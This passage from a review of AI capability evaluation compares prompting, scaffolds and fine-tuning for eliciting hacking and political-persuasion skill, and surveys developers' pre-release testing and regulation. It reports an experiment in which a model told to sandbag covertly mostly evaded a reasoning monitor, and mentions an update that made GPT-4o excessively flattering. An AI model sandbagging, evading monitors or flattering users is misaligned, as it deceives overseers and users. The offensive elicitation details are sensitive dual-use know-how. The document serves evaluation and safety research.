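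Most of the gain came from repeated attempts. After ten attempts, the agent with revised prompts had solved 29.3 of the 36 challenges on average, and the unchanged agent 29.0. The lead never reached one challenge. Eight GPU-hours allow at most 15 rounds of prompt revision or 33 plain attempts. Wei and colleagues ranked prompt revision first at that budget, but its advantage over simple repetition appears small, judging by the number of challenges solved.

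Extending attempts beyond about 40 rounds did not help. In one run with a 60-round limit, the agent got stuck at the fifth round and repeated the same output until the end. Long attempts also use more compute, and the budget allows only five attempts of 50 rounds each.

Redesigning the workflow gave the largest gain for an attacker who gets only one attempt. The original agent had failed about three challenges per run because of badly formatted output. The redesign eliminated these failures, though more attempts then ran out of rounds. Nine redesigns did no better than two on the test challenges.

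Wei and colleagues recommend that testers raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

### Fine-tuning against prompt revision

Revising the prompt improved the agent more than fine-tuning did for the same compute. The fine-tuning used 33 successful attempts at the development challenges. Collecting them, training on them and testing the result took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours, which left enough for at most three further attempts at each challenge.

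It is doubtful whether the fine-tuned agent improved at all on unseen challenges. Wei and colleagues report that after five passes through the training data, the model beat the original at every number of attempts allowed. But in their appendix, the same model fails an average of 16.8 of the 36 test challenges per run, compared with 16.2 for the original. That difference is too small to mean much in either direction, so any gain on a single attempt was probably slight. The test and development challenges also came from the same collection, which should have made it easier for the training to carry over to the test.

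One would expect a small gain from this kind of training, because the agent learned only from challenges it had already solved, much as Roger's password-locked models practised on short lists they could already add up. Training for ten passes made the agent more reliable on the development challenges but less varied, and its score with many attempts fell. The average number of runs in which it got stuck on one approach doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8. In the curve that Wallace and colleagues fitted to gpt-oss, p is the chance of success on one attempt and α is the independence of the attempts. In those terms, more training seems to raise p but lower α.

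The comparison somewhat understates the value of fine-tuning, because an attacker can fine-tune a model once and use it on any number of targets, but has to revise the prompt again for each one. An attacker with only one attempt can also use a fine-tuned model, but can't revise a prompt after failing. With one attempt, though, redesigning the workflow took less compute than fine-tuning and improved results more.

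### Room for improvement

The starting agent was weak outside InterCode CTF, a fairly easy collection of challenges. It solved about 2.6 of the 40 challenges in Cybench and 6.5 of the 200 in the NYU CTF test set, which are both harder, and raising its rounds from 10 to 30 made almost no difference. InterCode suited these methods because the agent could solve many of its challenges some of the time, and the methods can do little for a model that almost never succeeds.

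An agent's starting score can also be too high to leave much room for improvement. *Capture the Flags* (2026) notes that plain agents now solve most of InterCode and that several of the benchmark's challenges no longer separate strong models from weak ones. If an agent starts at 90%, its score can't rise by more than about 11% in relative terms, however much its skill increases.

The Qwen model was thus in a favourable middle position, losing about three challenges per run to formatting alone. Hacking training barely improved gpt-oss, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning as an agent and presumably had fewer such easily fixed mistakes left. Because the two studies used different challenges, we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the models. Still, the contrast makes it unsafe to apply either the 40% gain or the near-zero one to another model without testing it.

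### Training smaller models

Other researchers have obtained clearer gains from fine-tuning by using more or better examples. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 486 runs that had captured the flag, and reported gains of up to 11.6 points. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained models on 9,464 generated runs, almost twenty times as many. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 1,000 walkthroughs of simulated break-ins. It completed about 73% of AutoPenBench, a set of 33 such exercises, which is more than double the original model's rate.

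These gains may not all come from better hacking. If the training and test challenges overlap, the model might partly remember the answers. An agent can also get the correct flag by guessing or from a leaked answer, and training on such runs would teach the model to do the same.

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B, a very small model, for privilege escalation, in which an agent that already has an ordinary account on a Linux computer tries to gain full control of it. To avoid overlap between training and test, they used artificial practice machines that shared no passwords or file locations with the test. They first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 successful runs by a stronger open-weight model, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for gaining control. The test had 12 scenarios, with ten runs of each and a limit of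 20 rounds per run.

| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original | 40.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 79.2% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, no hacking training | 51.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no hacking training | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no hacking training | 100% |

The training cost about $121, so a low-budget attacker could afford a gain of more than 50 points. Unlike self-training, it required examples from a stronger model. Those examples account for most of the improvement, which doesn't fit well with the survey's view that reinforcement learning produces the largest gains. Reinforcement learning may still have needed the examples as a starting point.

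A better prompt would probably not have made the original model as successful as the fully trained one. Across the three prompts that Normann and colleagues tested, the original model's success rate ranged from 21.7% to 42.1%, and the fully trained model's from 88.3% to 91.7%, though three prompts are a small sample.

The trained model failed only on the one type of weakness that the researchers had deliberately left out of training, where it succeeded in 2 of 10 runs. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model that the researchers had not trained to hack, succeeded in all ten. An attacker who trains a small model can therefore get one that is good at exploiting the types of weakness it was trained on, but a larger model may do better on unfamiliar ones.

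Longer training also made the model worse on new practice machines. Its success rate on them fell from a peak of 90% to 87% by the end of training with the reward the researchers chose, and from 90% to 75% with another reward. A tester who looked only at the final version would have underestimated what the training could achieve.

These results don't show that fine-tuning would help the strongest models as much. The trained models had at most 32 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.7 already solved every run of the privilege-escalation test, so the test could not have measured any improvement from fine-tuning it.

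### Stronger models with their weights unchanged

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that large gains from prompts and scaffolds persist in stronger models. It let four large open-weight models rewrite the scaffold around them after each failure. They could change the agent's strategy, its rules for using the computer, the way it received results and a library of techniques. The system kept several versions of the agent and built on the more promising ones, so that a bad change would not spoil all the later attempts.

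The table gives the percentage of 200 NYU CTF challenges that each model solved.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts | Sixteen attempts | Up to sixteen, with a revised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 30.4 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 20.3 | 35.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.5 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 29.2 |

Across all the study's benchmarks, going from four plain attempts to sixteen added only 1.4 points on average, while revising the scaffold added 13.6 points to the sixteen-attempt score. Kimi-K2.5 started as the strongest model and gained about as much on the NYU challenges as any other.

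This exposes a weakness in Wei and colleagues' advice to keep adding attempts until the score levels off. A tester who followed it here would have stopped after about four attempts and seen no sign that a better scaffold could solve many more challenges. Self-revision also helped much more here than in the 2025 experiment, possibly because the challenges were harder and the revisions went well beyond a few lines of advice. The comparison matches the number of attempts but not the total compute, because diagnosing failures and rewriting the scaffold required extra model calls. A simpler method of accumulating written advice often did worse than sixteen plain attempts, although the researchers gave it only four attempts.

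In *SelfOp*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) improved two closed OpenAI models without changing their weights or scaffold. Their method runs the agent on fewer than 200 training tasks, has the same model work out why it failed, and adds a lesson to the agent's instructions only if similar mistakes recur across tasks. They tested it on CyberGym, where the agent must reproduce known flaws in real software.

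The revised instructions raised GPT-5.4-mini from 38% to 55% and the stronger GPT-5.4 from 49% to 67.5%. These are relative gains of 45% and 38%, close to the result on InterCode CTF, though the stronger model gained slightly more in percentage points. A tester who gave a helpful-only version of GPT-5.4 ordinary instructions could miss a gain of this size, and finding it would not require fine-tuning. However, the method used descriptions of the flaws and their published repairs as guidance, which an attacker looking for unknown flaws would not have for the target itself.

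The instructions also worked on models that hadn't written them. GPT-5.4's instructions raised GPT-5.4-mini to 65%, and GPT-5.4-mini's instructions raised GPT-5.4 to 62%. An attacker could therefore do much of the trial and error on a cheap model and save the expensive one for the real target.

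## Training models to persuade, compared with prompting them to

Revising the prompt worked better than fine-tuning for Wei and colleagues' hacking agent. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison of prompting and training for political persuasion, a skill that someone running an influence campaign would want. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested eight ways of prompting models to change people's minds and three ways of optimising them to do so.

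Persuasion suits this comparison because models generally attempt it. A model that refuses questions about pathogens will usually still argue for a change in tax policy. Any gain from training should therefore come from added skill, and removing refusals should contribute little or nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues report no refusal rates, so we can only infer that their models generally complied. But every model they went on to optimise already moved opinions by several points, which it could hardly have done if it usually refused.

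### Measuring a change of opinion

The study consisted of three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model for between two and ten turns, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and gave it one of eight strategies at random. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

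A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect of a model is the difference between the two groups afterwards, adjusted for what people thought at the start:

persuasive effect = average agreement after talking to the model − average agreement in the control group

If the first average were 68 and the second 60, for example, the effect would be 8 percentage points.

Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. A developer who tested persuasion only with single messages would have missed about a third of the effect.

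### Imitating conversations and choosing replies

The researchers tried all three kinds of optimisation on two open-weight Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. They had first trained both on 100,000 ordinary dialogues so the models could hold a conversation. These versions, which had no training in persuasion, were the baseline.

For supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

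The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn the Llama model wrote twelve candidate replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. The third method combined the first two, with the fine-tuned Llama writing the candidates.

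Hackenburg and colleagues class all three as post-training, but the reward model works more like a scaffold. It selects among replies that the persuading model could already write, and it leaves that model's weights unchanged. Using it is still optimisation toward the adversary's goal, because the reward model was trained on measured changes of opinion.

A simple calculation shows what such selection can and can't do. Suppose that the persuasive effects of a model's possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with the real effects. Choosing the best-scoring of k replies then improves the average reply by

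expected gain = ρ × σ × m(k)

where m(k) is the average highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20, so eight more candidates raise the gain by only about 15%. If a model writes nearly the same reply every time, σ is close to zero and even a perfect reward model adds almost nothing.

Choosing the best of twelve candidate replies at each turn can produce a conversation that the model would almost never produce without selection. With a single attempt per turn, the model has a one in twelve chance of writing the best of the twelve on a given turn, and about a one in 36 million chance of doing so seven turns in a row. A persuader can't undo the effect of a failed reply on the other person, so it has to test candidates before sending one.

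### What each method added

The table gives the persuasive effect in percentage points, and the gain relative to the same model without persuasion training.

| Method | Llama 8B | Relative gain | Llama 405B | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion training | 5.9 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.7 | 13% | 7.8 | 2% |
| Reply selection | 9.0 | 51% | 9.8 | 28% |
| Both | 9.1 | 53% | 9.9 | 30% |

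Across the two models, selection added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3, or about 32%. Fine-tuning added an estimated 0.26 points, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.69, so it may have had no effect.

The best prompt, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, did about as well as selection. Averaged over the experiments and a wider range of models, it moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, a gain of 2.29 points, or 27%. The gain from selection has a different baseline, a mixture of all eight prompts. Against the average of those eight, the information prompt gained about 2.0 points, still close to the 2.32 from selection.

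An attacker can copy the prompt in seconds, while training the reward model took tens of thousands of conversations with real people. But an attacker could use both, since selecting replies with the reward model added to the effect of whichever prompt the model had. Hackenburg and colleagues think their result understates how much selection can increase persuasion, because the reward model only compared replies written under the same prompt.

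The best prompt was not obvious in advance either. Two strategies from research on human persuasion, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views first), did worse than the bare instruction. A tester who chose deep canvassing based on that research would have measured an effect nearly 4 points smaller than that of the information prompt. Like training, finding the best prompt meant optimizing for persuasion, using people's opinions to score each prompt.

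It is less clear why fine-tuning did so little. As with gpt-oss, there was no suppressed skill for demonstrations to restore, and the demonstrations may also have been poor. Some people are much easier to persuade than others, so many of the "most persuasive" conversations were probably with those people. The researchers did not try reinforcement learning with the reward model's score as the reward, which would have changed the talking model's weights. Their result is therefore evidence against imitation as a way to train a persuader, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of task-specific fine-tuning.

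### A small model with a large judge

With selection, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That version moved opinions by 8.6 points in the same experiment. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg describes very small models as "fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

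That description is misleading about how the small model caught up with GPT-4o. Fine-tuning alone raised it from 5.9 to 6.7 points, well short of GPT-4o. The rest of the gain came from using a reward model to select among its outputs, and that reward model was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use these methods to get around the safeguards on large closed models. To repeat the result, such people could run the small Llama themselves, but they would also need OpenAI's fine-tuning service or an open-weight model that judges replies equally well. The study did not test whether a smaller reward model would work.

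### Models their developers had already trained

The researchers also applied selection to closed models from OpenAI and xAI. Many of these models could not be given supervised fine-tuning, but selection needs only the text of their replies. The second experiment used 12 candidate replies per turn, and the third used 20.

| Model | Candidates | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
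| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 12 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 20 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 20 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The average gain was 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8, or about 6%. With 12 candidates there was no sign of a gain, and with 20 it was 0.80 points. The extra candidates alone can't explain much of that difference, but the estimate from the second experiment is too imprecise to rule out a small gain.

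Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' training makes a model's replies more consistent, which would make σ smaller in the formula above and give the reward model less variation to select from.

In the third experiment, which used only closed models, the information prompt still beat the bare instruction by 2.81 points, three and a half times the gain from selection. A tester with limited time would therefore have done better to look for a good prompt.

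OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 had a larger effect than either. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, although the researchers believe the two versions are the same size. They estimate that using 100 times as much computing power for pre-training would add only 3.2 points. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which change was responsible or whether persuasion was its purpose. Testing one version may therefore reveal little about how persuasive the next will be, even when the developer isn't trying to make it more persuasive.

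To estimate what someone could achieve by combining all these methods, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the combinations of AI model, prompt, personal information and selection that should work best. The 500 conversations it ranked highest moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for a typical condition. Much of that difference comes from choosing a better AI model, so it doesn't measure the elicitation gap of any single model. But the 15.9-point average is also about 3 points above the best result in the table, which averages over good and bad prompts.

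Gains of this size are hard to measure. About 7,800 people took part in the comparisons for the small Llama, and each effect still had a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 points. With a tenth as many people, the error would be about three times as large, and a developer could easily miss even the 3-point gain from selection.

### What happened to accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims that the models made. It rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

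Reply selection lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning, which barely affected persuasion, raised it by 4.9 points. The information prompt reduced accuracy more than reply selection did. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% with the other prompts. That version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor.

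Across the prompts, persuasion rose with the number of claims the model made, true or false, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim in a conversation. Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told the large Llama to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making a great many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

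The number of claims explains the success of the information prompt better than the success of selection. In the first two experiments, the prompt added about six claims per conversation compared with the bare instruction. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for 1.8 points, not far from the gain the researchers measured. Selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models, which would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Unless each claim persuades much more under selection, the reward model must have been selecting for something else, perhaps how well an argument suited the conversation so far.

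### Prompted models against expert persuaders

Prompting has since been enough to beat expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To change political attitudes, they all used the information strategy that had done best in 2025.

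Their opponents included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models beat them by a further 4.6. Coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but did not close it. (The control group in these experiments chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political, and there were only ten issues, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025.)

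None of the experiments trained a model to persuade or used a reward model to select replies, so they can't show whether training still adds anything to a well-prompted current model. The 2025 results suggest the gain would be small, since selecting replies added little to models that developers had already trained. But selecting from 20 candidates added about a point to each of the two most persuasive models, so a strong starting score did not prevent improvement. The models may still have room to improve even though they beat the debaters, because nobody knows how persuasive a conversation can be.

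The 2026 scores are lower bounds for an adversary who can also train or select, but they may overstate what an adversary under tighter conditions could achieve. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters. That loss is larger than the gain from any of the 2025 training methods, so a threat model for persuasion has to cover both how the adversary will reach people and whether they can train the model. The effect also faded, with 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remaining in a follow-up five to ten months later.

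The best prompt also depended on the goal. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Earlier research had found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act, so the researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The model raised donations by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. A reward model trained on changes in political attitudes might have chosen the wrong replies for this task, so an attacker would probably need new data for each goal.

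Such data is expensive to collect, and AISI limits who can reuse the data it has. Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 example conversations from the 2026 experiments. They say they withheld the rest because the transcripts often contain personal data and because people could use transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion to train persuasive models.

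## What developers test before release and what the rules ask

AISI held back most of its persuasion transcripts because people could use them to train persuasive models. Developers face the same problem when they consider training a model on a dangerous task to test it. In their 2026 reports, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI describe testing safeguarded and helpful-only versions of their closed models, usually with added tools and prompts. The clearest case of a developer training a model for the dangerous task itself is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

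### The versions that developers test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". OpenAI used prompts and scaffolds in its tests, and says that further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds might produce higher scores.

OpenAI tested different versions of Astra for different levels of danger. For the High level in biology, which concerns novices and known threats, it ran the safeguarded model and calculated each score twice. The table gives both scores as percentages, along with thresholds that OpenAI based on human experts' performance.

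| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The tacit-knowledge test is the only one on which the treatment of refusals decides whether Astra passes. It has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 questions that the model refused or answered only in part. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Astra would get 38 out of 44, or 86%, by that method. A helpful-only version would have to answer 10 of the 16 remaining questions correctly to reach the threshold of 48 correct answers. Testing one would have shown whether it could, but OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology anyway.

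On ProtocolQA, however, Astra falls short even if every refusal counts as a success, so only greater skill at the task could close the gap. This was also the test on which OpenAI's extra training failed to bring gpt-oss up to the experts' level.

The Critical level in biology covers models that can help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process without people. OpenAI trains its models to refuse much of the relevant work, so it used a helpful-only version for this testing. The table shows scores for both the helpful-only and refusal-trained versions where OpenAI reports them separately.

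| Task | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which altered virus shells will assemble | 0.528 | – | 0.600 |
| Predict how mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Predict which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict mutations as a virus and its host evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly worse on the protein task, and OpenAI reported the better of the two scores. Refusals evidently account for little of the gap between the model's scores and these thresholds.

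For an elicitation gap to change the result, the best score in the table would have to rise by about 14% on the first task, 50% on the second and two-thirds on the third. On the fourth, if the scores use natural logarithms, the helpful-only version would have to assign about 24 times as much probability to the mutations that actually occurred. OpenAI therefore has the most reason to try task-specific fine-tuning on the first task. Training and better scaffolds have raised scores on hacking tests by well over 14%, though scores on biological prediction may not improve in the same way.

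Astra could learn from data during these tests. On the first task, it received 5,000 labelled sequences and could run programs, so it could fit a statistical model to the data before predicting the rest. On the second, it saw about half of the laboratory measurements. The scores could therefore already include some of what fine-tuning might add. OpenAI also expects to change the thresholds, which are provisional.

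OpenAI does not specify in the card which version of Astra took the hacking tests. This matters less than it would in biology, because OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, the highest in its framework. A test that understates a model's ability can still establish that the model has a capability. In one trial, Astra could use up to 64 subordinate agents and took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser, then another 12 to adapt it to the official release. Fine-tuning might have made Astra faster, but it could not have raised its level.

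Meta says it aims for "realistic estimates of model capabilities under maximum elicitation". Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers tests of three configurations: the model without external safeguards, the full system that customers get, and a helpful-only variant that never had refusal training. None of the three was trained for a dangerous task. The method comes from Meta's earlier *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

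Meta calls the helpful-only variant an "upper-bound baseline". As with helpful-only o3, the variant can be an upper bound for API customers but not for a thief who can train the weights. The extra capability from such training probably wouldn't have changed how Meta classified the model. Meta placed the unprotected model at its "high risk" threshold in chemistry and biology and said that it could not rule out the same level in hacking, so more capability would only have confirmed the classification. The decision to release depended on whether the safeguards reduced the remaining risk enough.

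Anthropic takes the highest score from several training snapshots and a helpful-only version, as it did in its biology tests of Opus 5. For an earlier model, it also checked whether poor test results had causes other than lack of skill. The blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of this check in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from the dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

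Such a check should catch open refusals, but a more capable model might hide its underperformance. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions on which it had deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same instruction, the monitor caught nearly all the questions on which that model had sandbagged. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

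OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, so this is evidence about its ability to sandbag rather than its tendency to. But Clymer's case for prompting a helpful-only model depends on an argument that sandbagging is unlikely, and OpenAI can no longer base that argument on detecting sandbagging when it happens.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's relative weakness in hacking and biology partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. If so, an adversary who stole Opus 5 could supply some of the missing training, and a helpful-only test would not estimate how much the model would improve. By contrast, gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent, and further training on hacking challenges improved it little. It is unclear how much a thief could improve Opus 5 without Anthropic's data and methods.

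Google publishes its thresholds in a general framework and its results in separate reports. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the thresholds as capability levels at which models could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". Under that definition, a refusal is not evidence of safety, but removing mitigations is a smaller step than training the model to perform better. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons information, hacking, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

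After Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". A governance expert objected that Google might then publish no separate results for versions it had fine-tuned for coding or hacking. A test of the general model could understate those versions' abilities even if no adversary trained them, because the developer has already trained them for specific tasks.

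### How the company frameworks have changed

In the first draft of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to evaluate versions of its models that had no mitigations and were fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse. In the April 2025 version, it promised a weaker test, using a version that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds and the highest settings. It mentioned fine-tuning as a suitable step when it plans to release the weights. OpenAI has since acted consistently with that wording, giving the open-weight gpt-oss extra training and using helpful-only or refusal-adjusted versions to test Astra.

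Anthropic's policy changed in a similar direction. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, counted a model as dangerous if it could reach certain capabilities after further training that cost less than 1% of the original training run. For a model that cost $100 million to train, an attacker's budget would be $1 million. The 1% threshold was arbitrary, but it gave testers a definite budget B.

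In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic told testers to assume that attackers might find jailbreaks or steal the weights, and therefore to test models without harmlessness training. It also told them to consider what attackers could gain from fine-tuning, scaffolds and expert prompts. At a minimum, testers had to do basic fine-tuning so that the model would follow instructions, use tools and seldom refuse. A helpful-only model that can use tools meets that minimum. Anthropic has since revised the policy again.

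Google DeepMind has also published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, by its own account. Frequent revisions are reasonable while the methods are developing so quickly, but they make a promise about elicitation hard to rely on, because a company can delete a promise to fine-tune from its framework before the next model is ready.

### Which rules are binding

Developers wrote these frameworks voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them choose the elicitation method. This could discourage detailed promises, because a developer that commits to fine-tuning in every field takes on a legal duty that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids.

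The EU's AI Act is more specific. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, explains in more detail how a company can meet this requirement. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta declined.

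The Code's passage on elicitation comes closest to requiring task-specific fine-tuning. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The Code's examples include fine-tuning, prompts, scaffolds, tools and extra computation. Where the risk involves misuse, signatories' elicitation must also match what realistic misusers could achieve.

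How much elicitation a developer needs to do depends on its threat model. A helpful-only model with a good scaffold may be enough if the developer considers only API customers, but if it accepts that a capable group might steal the weights, it needs to train the model as that group would. Because the developer chooses the threat model before testing, a regulator checking the elicitation would have to examine the assumptions about theft as well as the test scores.

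A team with permission to fine-tune a model could still lack the time or computing power to do it well. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by a hypothetical developer, has separate standards for evaluation teams' qualifications, the resources they receive and the rigour of their tests.

### What evaluators of open models still lack

The threat model is simpler for open weights because anyone can download and train the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe 16 unsolved problems in managing these models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They regard tests that modify the model as necessary for estimating the real risk. Users can easily switch off external filters, and people have already published thousands of open language models fine-tuned to remove safeguards.

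A developer also can't correct a mistake in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the earlier version. It can't do that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome. If that is right, a test that only records whether safeguards survive is badly designed, because they will always fail with enough fine-tuning. Evaluators need to know how a model's score on dangerous tasks rises with the amount of training, data and skill, much as Wei and colleagues measured a hacking agent at different compute budgets. Evaluators have not agreed on the budget at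 which to stop testing.

Outside evaluators also often lack information about the training data. Filtering out weapons-related text worked for O'Brien and colleagues but made little difference to gpt-oss, and the two groups used different filters. Model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing it spent on filtering, so outsiders can't tell why one filter worked and another didn't. Without these details, when a model scores low, evaluators don't know whether to look for hidden knowledge or supply the missing text. Filtering out hacking-related text may also remove knowledge that defenders need.

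It is also hard to decide which model to test. Open models often pass through several developers, sometimes in different countries, who modify and redistribute them. A careful test of the original covers only the first version. The biology start-up in METR's hypothetical would need to run a new test after retraining gpt-oss. Nobody can easily track who is using such versions or what they have added, so evaluators have few real cases of misuse to check their assumptions about B against.

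### Cost and scarce data

Task-specific fine-tuning requires a separate model for each field, though the training doesn't have to be expensive. Normann and colleagues spent about $121 on a small hacking model, and one demonstration recovered much of Cedar's hidden skill. But frontier models are far larger, and the staff who prepare the tasks, check the rewards and repeat failed runs may cost more than the computing.

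Developers could limit the expense by training only where the result could change a decision. OpenAI would learn little about Astra's classification from more hacking training, because the model is already at the top level. It would learn more from the Critical biology tests, especially the one where a 14% improvement would reach the threshold. A model far below every threshold may not need the extra training either, as OpenAI judged for gpt-oss in AI research. This approach depends on the helpful-only score being roughly right, so it could fail badly if the model were sandbagging.

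Expert data is a harder constraint. Nobody has demonstrations of how to make many of the threats at the Critical level, and collecting them would itself be dangerous. Even harmless laboratory data is scarce. OpenAI's protein test uses unpublished measurements of 411 mutations, and its coronavirus test uses three newly studied viruses and 35 animal proteins. Developers can't use the same measurements both to train a model and to test whether the training worked.

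The adversary may face the same shortage of data. If OpenAI has to ask outside laboratories for unpublished data, a small group without such contacts probably can't get it, so a realistic test would leave that data out of training. A government with its own laboratories might have better data than the developer.

Developers can sometimes train a model without demonstrations of the dangerous task. They can use reinforcement learning if a program can score the result, or train on a harmless stand-in. But training on other tasks improved Cedar's hacking and not Oak's, so a developer who relies on stand-ins needs evidence that training on them also improves the dangerous skill.

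### An adversary without the weights

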